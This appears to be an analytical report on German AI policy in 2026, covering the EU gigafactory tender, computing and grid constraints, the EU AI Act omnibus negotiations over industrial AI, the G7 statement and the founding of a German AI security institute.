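The German government pressed for an award on the day the tender opened, as *Bundesregierung pocht auf Zuschlag für KI-Superrechenzentren* (2026) reported. An earlier plan for the country's big technology companies to bid together had failed, partly because SAP and Siemens held back. Several German groups therefore prepared to compete with each other: Deutsche Telekom, Schwarz Digits, the construction company Hochtief with the cloud provider Ionos, and smaller firms such as Impossible Cloud from Hamburg and Blue Swan from Bavaria. The cloud company Polarise (2026) announced in August that it planned to bid in a consortium.

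By late autumn, two of these bids were in difficulty. On 9 November, three days before the bidding deadline, Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, said he was "somewhat disappointed" by the tender, according to Bernhard in *Ausverkauft*. He had understood that 30 to 35 per cent utilisation was planned, but this applied only to the computing part of the investment and came to 10 to 15 per cent at most. Operators would also have to keep 60 per cent of capacity free for the public sector, and much of that might stand idle. He said his investors could not finance this at present and Telekom had not decided whether to invest. Höttges was also negotiating in public and had good reason to criticise the terms if he wanted better ones, but his complaint about empty capacity is close to what EFI had warned of.

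Vodafone and Ionos then left Hochtief's consortium, as Seyfferth (2026) reported on 4 December in *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium*, citing the *Handelsblatt*. A news report from the previous day, *Bericht* (2026), still called Hochtief's bid "planned", three weeks after the original deadline of 12 November, so it is unclear whether that deadline held.

As of early December 2026, no German consortium has won a gigafactory. The EU intends to choose the winners in early 2027 so building can start that year, and wants the sites operational by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). A German site could open about six months late and still meet Germany's own 2028 target.

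### Four times a small number

Germany aims to quadruple its AI computing capacity by 2030, but it starts from very little. In 2025 its publicly documented large data centres had computing power equivalent to about 26,000 H100 chips, by EFI's count, and Jülich alone appears to account for most of that. Quadrupling that figure would take 104,000. A single gigafactory of the larger class would be enough, and so might the data centre that Schwarz Digits has announced, with up to 100,000 chips. The real starting level is probably higher, because the underlying data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of large data centres worldwide. The roadmap's milestone gives no starting level. Progress would be measured by the electrical capacity of data centres, which is a poor guide to computing power because newer chips do more computing per megawatt.

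Germany's planned computing capacity is small compared with that of the United States. Colossus, the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, had about 200,000 Nvidia chips in 2025. If Germany reaches 104,000 in 2030, the whole country will have about half as many as that one site had five years earlier. The biggest American sites now draw around a gigawatt of power. Telekom's AI data centre in Munich, one of Germany's most prominent, is growing to 20 megawatts, about a fiftieth of that. Höttges thinks a German gigafactory could reach hundreds of megawatts if everything needed for it were in place.

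Public bodies run most of Germany's AI computing capacity, and EU state aid law lets companies use these machines only for research that is still some way from the market. A private data centre or a gigafactory would remove that restriction, which is a better reason to build one than the goal of quadrupling capacity.

### Electricity and grid connections

Electricity can make up about half of a data centre's running costs, and German prices are high by international standards. France and the Nordic countries have cheaper power and spare capacity in their grids. Germany's grid has the least spare capacity around Frankfurt and Berlin, where operators most want to build. EFI found that a new data centre can wait up to seven years for a grid connection. That is longer than the working life of its chips, and a site that applied in 2026 might not get power until after the 2030 target date.

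Telekom's managers see finding enough customers as the main obstacle. Höttges said that neither location nor power supply was the limiting factor for a gigafactory. His board colleague Ferri Abolhassan said that money, land and electricity were available, but that everyone who offered them asked whether Telekom could fill the capacity. Telekom's Munich site, which opened in February 2026, is sold out, according to Abolhassan. Its users include Siemens and Daimler Truck, and developers are training a German language model called Soofi there. The first stage cost about a billion euros, and Telekom is now spending almost 250 million more to double the number of chips. Bernhard reports no delivery date for the additional chips.

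EFI's warning and Telekom's experience are more compatible than they seem. Telekom already has a site and a connection in Munich and can add chips as orders come in. A newcomer that needs hundreds of megawatts has to secure the power years before it knows who its customers will be. Gradual expansion is safer for a company but is unlikely to produce anything on the American scale by 2030.

### The investment summit of October 2026

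Much of the money will have to come from companies, and in October 2026 the government invited them to an investment summit. According to the economy ministry, Amazon, Nvidia and others pledged more than 225 billion euros. EFI estimates that public and private AI-related spending in Germany totaled about 20 billion euros in 2023. The pledges are more than ten times that amount, so they must cover many years, a great deal besides AI, or both.

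It is also unclear how much of the money is new. Amazon pledged 16 billion euros, which critics say is close to what it usually spends in Germany in a year. If they are right, the pledge may add little to Amazon's normal spending. The ministry's single total doesn't show what period each company's pledge covers, what the company had announced earlier or what it would have spent without the summit.

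The government still has reason to welcome companies' investment pledges. Companies can build elsewhere in Europe, often with cheaper electricity, so their decision to keep investing in Germany is valuable even if they invest no more than before. A public pledge also gives the government something to hold a company to. And the companies' data centres add computing capacity sooner than projects from a European competition that has no winner yet.

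American investment in German computing power does not necessarily bring digital sovereignty. The roadmap's computing target counts capacity in Germany regardless of who owns it, so Amazon could help the government meet it. But American law can oblige American companies to hand over data that they store in Europe. The EFI panel made this point about "OpenAI for Germany", a service that SAP and OpenAI announced for the public sector in 2025. The service runs in European data centres but uses Microsoft technology, and the panel concluded that it guarantees neither technological independence nor control over data. Nvidia has more than 80 per cent of the market for the graphics chips used in AI, so part of almost any investment in German computing power flows back to it.

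### The AI task force and its 18 months

The government's AI task force presented its report on 2 November 2026, the day Merz spoke at the Digital Summit. The report builds on the dual strategy and contains 18 measures, with indicators for 2030.

The task force gives Germany at most 18 months to decide its main direction in AI, a period that ends at the beginning of May 2028. By then, according to the government's timetable, Germany should have access to a base model and new supercomputers in Munich and Stuttgart. The gigafactory would not be running yet, and the frontier model would be about two years away. The deadline is a political judgement that no one can verify in advance. But if the task force is right, the important decisions, including those about money, will have to be made in the federal budgets for 2027 and 2028, well before anyone can tell whether the targets for 2030 are realistic.

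Funding is the weakest part of the plan. Leisegang is right that the government is spending a fraction of what American companies invest in AI, though no European state could match those companies from its budget, and the government is counting on private capital. The Commission on Competition and AI, an expert panel that gave the government 20 recommendations in 2026, wanted 10 per cent of the special fund for the armed forces to go to data centres, AI and other innovative technology. The economy minister, Katherina Reiche, and the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, both support this idea. heise online also lists an independently managed state investment fund on the Singapore model among the panel's ideas. Either proposal would give the roadmap funding on a scale that its budget reservation does not guarantee.

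Money would not remove all the obstacles. The Ifo Institute considers Germany poorly prepared for the AI boom, citing weaknesses, such as the skills shortage, that data centres cannot fix. That may be a little harsh on companies, whose use of AI more than doubled in two years. But Germany ranked only eighth in the EU in 2025 for the share of companies using AI, while Denmark ranked first with 42 per cent.

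## Merz, the EU AI Act and international statements on AI

Merz also wants to help German companies by easing the rules on AI, which would cost the federal budget almost nothing. The main rules are European, so he needs the support of other EU governments and the European Parliament to change them. In October 2025 Germany wanted some duties to start later, and by April 2026 it wanted an exemption for industrial AI. In May 2026 Merz got much of what he wanted for machines but much less for other products.

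### How the AI Act treats a machine

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI according to the risk it poses. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Companies that offer chatbots or image generators have to make clear that people are dealing with AI. Most everyday software, such as spam filters, is subject to hardly any requirements. Separate rules apply to developers of large general-purpose models. The German campaign was mostly about high-risk systems, which face the strictest requirements short of a ban.

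Some AI is high-risk because of its use, for example in biometric surveillance or critical infrastructure. Lawyers call these systems stand-alone. AI inside a lift, a toy or another product with its own EU safety law is high-risk if it is a safety component and that law requires an outside body to assess the product.

The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, train it on suitable data, document how it works, keep logs and make sure people can oversee it. After the sale, the provider has to monitor the system and report serious incidents. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that these duties deal with dangers specific to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack.

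A robot arm in a car factory might work next to people, with a camera watching the space around it and a trained model that stops the arm when a hand or head gets in the way. Machinery law requires the manufacturer to show that the arm brakes in time and that its emergency stop works. Under the AI Act of 2024, the manufacturer would also have had to show, for instance, that the model recognises a hand in a dark glove and still works with dust on the lens. The arm would have fallen under both laws because the model has a safety function, and machinery law requires an outside check of safety functions that rely on self-learning software. If the AI had only planned movements that save electricity, it would not have been high-risk.

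German industry calls this double regulation because the manufacturer would have had to assess risks, compile technical files and demonstrate conformity under both laws. But the Act already allowed companies to cover the AI requirements in their existing risk and quality management, so the work probably would not have come close to doubling. The European Parliament and Council say the Act complements product law without duplicating it, though they concede that it might overlap with machinery law.

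### From delay to exemption

In 2025, the German government asked for duties under the EU AI Act to be delayed and simplified. A delay would postpone the duties without changing them, and simplification would make compliance easier for products that stay under the Act. In April 2026, Merz called for an exemption, which would take the exempted products out of the Act.

In October 2025 the German government sent Brussels a list of more than ten pages on the EU's digital laws, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. Its main request on AI was to delay the high-risk duties by a year, an idea Wildberger had raised months before. It also wanted all small and medium-sized companies to be allowed the simplified quality management that the Act reserved for the very smallest. heise online warned that this would free 99 per cent of EU companies from many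 duties. That looks exaggerated, because the change would only simplify quality management.

The government went further in another request, asking to abolish the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which public authorities and some companies consider whom a high-risk system might harm before they use it. Product safety law has no real substitute for this assessment. Ministries had negotiated the government's list for weeks, so it does not necessarily reflect Merz's own priorities.

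At the Berlin summit in November, the French and German governments welcomed a delay. The Commission was due to present its own proposals the next day.

Merz was still fairly vague about AI rules when he spoke to industry leaders in Antwerp in February 2026. The Federal Chancellery's *The time to act is now* (2026) lists fewer AI rules as one of several measures for the single market, alongside a common energy market and better merger rules. His most specific proposal for cutting bureaucracy concerned permits in general. A project would count as approved if the authority did not decide in time.

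On 19 April, at the Hannover Messe industrial fair, Merz promised to ease the EU's rules on AI and "where possible, to exempt industrial AI from the current regulatory straightjacket", according to Reuters' *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation*. He thought industrial AI needed more freedom than consumer AI.

According to heise online's *Chancellor Merz*, his reason was that Brussels had planned the rules many years ago without anticipating how widely people would use AI. This is a fair point about chatbots, which became popular only after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. It is a weaker argument for exempting machines, because the Act's drafters plainly had safety components in mind.

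The next day, also in Hanover, Merz said he was open to changing the EU's data protection law and other rules if companies needed this to make better use of their data (*Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz bei einer Veranstaltung der Initiative*, 2026). He acknowledged that many people feared losing their jobs to AI. He said the question was now how to use AI responsibly, rather than whether Germany wanted it.

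### The dispute in Brussels and Berlin

By then the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, were negotiating the AI omnibus. The centre-right EPP group in Parliament, to which the CDU and CSU belong, wanted to take most industrial AI, including medical technology, out of the Act. Merz shared this demand, according to heise online's *Blockade in Brussels*. Several member states and the centre-left opposed it, as The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown* reported, and the talks broke down later in April.

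Merz's coalition partner, the SPD, also opposed it. SPD lawmakers wrote to the German members of the European Parliament, urging them to oppose changes that would weaken the Act. They argued that exemptions for particular sectors would make the rules inconsistent, leave gaps and reduce protection, especially for consumers. This account comes from CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules*, which relies on a report by the news site Euractiv. The coalition agreement had promised to apply the Act with little bureaucracy, which the SPD could support without wanting exemptions.

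Industry associations supported Merz. Hartmut Rauen of the VDMA, which represents machinery makers, said the Act was causing uncertainty and delaying the use of AI in factories, according to PlasticPortal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. He thought Merz's call had come at exactly the right time. But the VDMA warned lawmakers during the negotiations that a partial solution might create even more confusion, and it preferred to keep the original rules if they could not agree on a real simplification.

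Supporters of lighter rules also argue that strict rules drive investment to the United States. But when start-ups leave Europe, Merz himself mainly blames a shortage of capital, as he did again in May in *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz beim Verband der Elektro- und Digitalindustrie (ZVEI)* (2026). Exempting machines from the AI Act would do little to ease that shortage.

The case for keeping industrial AI under the Act is strongest where a mistake can injure someone, such as when a robot arm's model fails to detect a worker's hand. Machinery law also protects workers, but a plain exemption from the Act would have removed many of the specific requirements for the model. In medical technology, patients' rights are also at stake, because a diagnostic system can be safe as a device and still work worse for some groups of patients.

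Both sides could appeal to legal certainty. Companies were preparing for duties without technical standards for how to comply. After the talks failed, the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament complained that European companies that had prepared now faced "regulatory chaos". Without a deal, the first duties for high-risk AI systems would start in August even if the standards were not ready.

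### What the AI omnibus changed

The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks. Critics accused Europe of giving in to big technology companies, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) noted, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

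| German request | Result |
|---|---|
| One-year delay for stand-alone high-risk systems (October 2025) | 16 months, to 2 December 2027 |
| One-year delay for high-risk AI in products (October 2025) | One year, to 2 August 2028 |
| Easier quality management for all small and medium-sized companies (October 2025) | Granted |
| No fundamental rights impact assessment (October 2025) | Not among the changes the legislators explain |
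| Exemption for industrial AI where possible (April 2026) | Machinery largely exempt; medical devices, toys, lifts and boats still covered |

Most of the high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machines, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028. The maker of the robot arm will therefore deal mainly with one law instead of two, but will still have to show that the model works reliably. If the Commission does this properly, workers should be about as well protected as under the original Act, but a year later.

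For the other products, the omnibus offers weaker relief. Where a sector's own law has similar requirements for AI, the Commission can limit the Act's duties on those points, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. It must not lower the level of protection. The federation of German industries (BDI) welcomed the deal in *AI Act Omnibus* but still saw a risk of overlapping rules in many sectors.

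A new definition of "safety component" helps companies in all these sectors. AI now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems that only add convenience or improve performance do not count.

Some changes made the Act stricter. It now bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The negotiators also reinstated a duty to register certain systems that their providers consider exempt from the high-risk class.

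Merz presented the result as a success. On 20 May he told the electrical and digital industry association ZVEI that largely exempting machines from the Act had been important to him. He said Germany could now make full use of AI in that industry, and that regulation must make innovation possible. On 23 June Merz (2026), in *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz beim Tag der Industrie*, called the change an "overdue correction" and said persuading the other member states had taken considerable effort.

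Merz can fairly claim credit for the change for machines, given how many had opposed it. His claim that other industries now also had a much better chance to use AI is weaker, because they gained time and a clearer definition, but only machinery was exempted from most of the Act. He did not mention in either speech that the Commission has to add matching requirements to machinery law.

### Germany's own delay

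The legislators gave two main reasons for the later dates: technical standards were not ready, and member states, including Germany, had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities. In a parliamentary question that the Bundesregierung (2025) answered in November 2025, the Left party complained that the government had missed the 2 August deadline for publishing the authorities' contact details. There was still no government draft of the necessary law, and the draft 2026 budget contained no money for enforcement. Merz had taken office only three months before the deadline, so his government does not bear all the blame, but the law was still unfinished when he spoke in Hanover in April 2026.

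The law makes the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates electricity grids and telecoms, responsible for supervising AI in Germany. The agency has little authority over frontier models, because the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and most AI systems that the models' developers build on them. The agency will mainly supervise companies that offer or use other AI systems.

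### The G7 statement of June 2025

Merz had been Chancellor for six weeks when the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, met in Kananaskis, Canada. Its leaders agreed on six joint statements, including one on AI, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders sign joint statements on critical minerals, AI* (2025). Because the United States, Canada, Japan and four European countries all had to accept the AI statement, it is better evidence of what Germany was prepared to sign than of Merz's personal views.

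In the statement, the leaders of the G7 (2025) treat AI mainly as a source of prosperity. They promise to keep investing in programmes that help small companies adopt AI, including access to computing power. They also plan a guide with tested examples, and exchanges that bring AI specialists into businesses. For public services, they announce a competition, a series of "Rapid Solution Labs" and a catalogue of AI tools that governments can share. Later in 2025, the ministers of the G7 (2025) reported that they had held the labs and were still developing the catalogue.

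The leaders acknowledge that AI will put growing pressure on electricity grids. They told their ministers to deliver an energy work plan by the end of 2025, one of the few commitments with a date. Many of the others are loosely worded, with phrases such as "we intend to" and "explore strategic investments".

The leaders say little about risk. The word appears once, in a passage on developing countries' fear of disruption and exclusion. They want AI to be "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" and to respect privacy and human rights, but they set no requirements for developers. Their most specific promise is to raise awareness of a reporting scheme under the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The statement does not mention testing frontier models, AI-assisted weapons or loss of control.

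### The German AI security institute

Germany had made a clearer commitment on safety a year before Kananaskis, under Merz's predecessor Olaf Scholz. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it joined other countries in supporting public institutes that study and test advanced AI. On 8 June 2026 the National Security Council, which Merz chairs and which brings together ministers and the security agencies, decided to found a German institute, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

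The institute advises the government on what advanced models can do and how dangerous they are, but has no regulatory powers. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) says it began as a "virtual" body with a small core at two existing authorities, the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency. The official launch followed on 31 August, with no ceremony or photo call, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

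The institute's remit is still unsettled. The council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity. The digital ministry wants to broaden the institute in a second phase and have it assess the opportunities of AI as well as the risks. Outside proposals would add chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and the loss of human control over AI to its remit.

The link with the Federal Network Agency could also cause problems. Interest groups want the institute clearly separate from the regulators, because AI developers may be reluctant to share sensitive information with an authority that can penalise them. Pralle and colleagues suggest a state-owned limited company. That form could also make it easier to pay the salaries AI specialists expect, although Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* argues that paying them would also require a legal exception. As of October 2026,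 the institute's permanent legal form and location had not been decided.

Bitkom wants the institute to receive at least 100 million euros for the first two years and 75 million a year after that. This would put it on the scale of its British model, which has an annual budget of about 76 million euros and more than 250 staff. Bitkom also wants support from the top of government, as in Britain, where the prime minister at the time personally helped recruit the first experts. Merz chaired the council that approved the institute, but it is unclear whether he has done anything similar.

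Even with enough money and staff, the institute would need access to the models. Developers voluntarily let the British institute test unreleased models, which Bitkom attributes to the quality of its research. A new German institute would still have to earn developers' trust. After the export controls of June 2026, it may also need the American government's consent.
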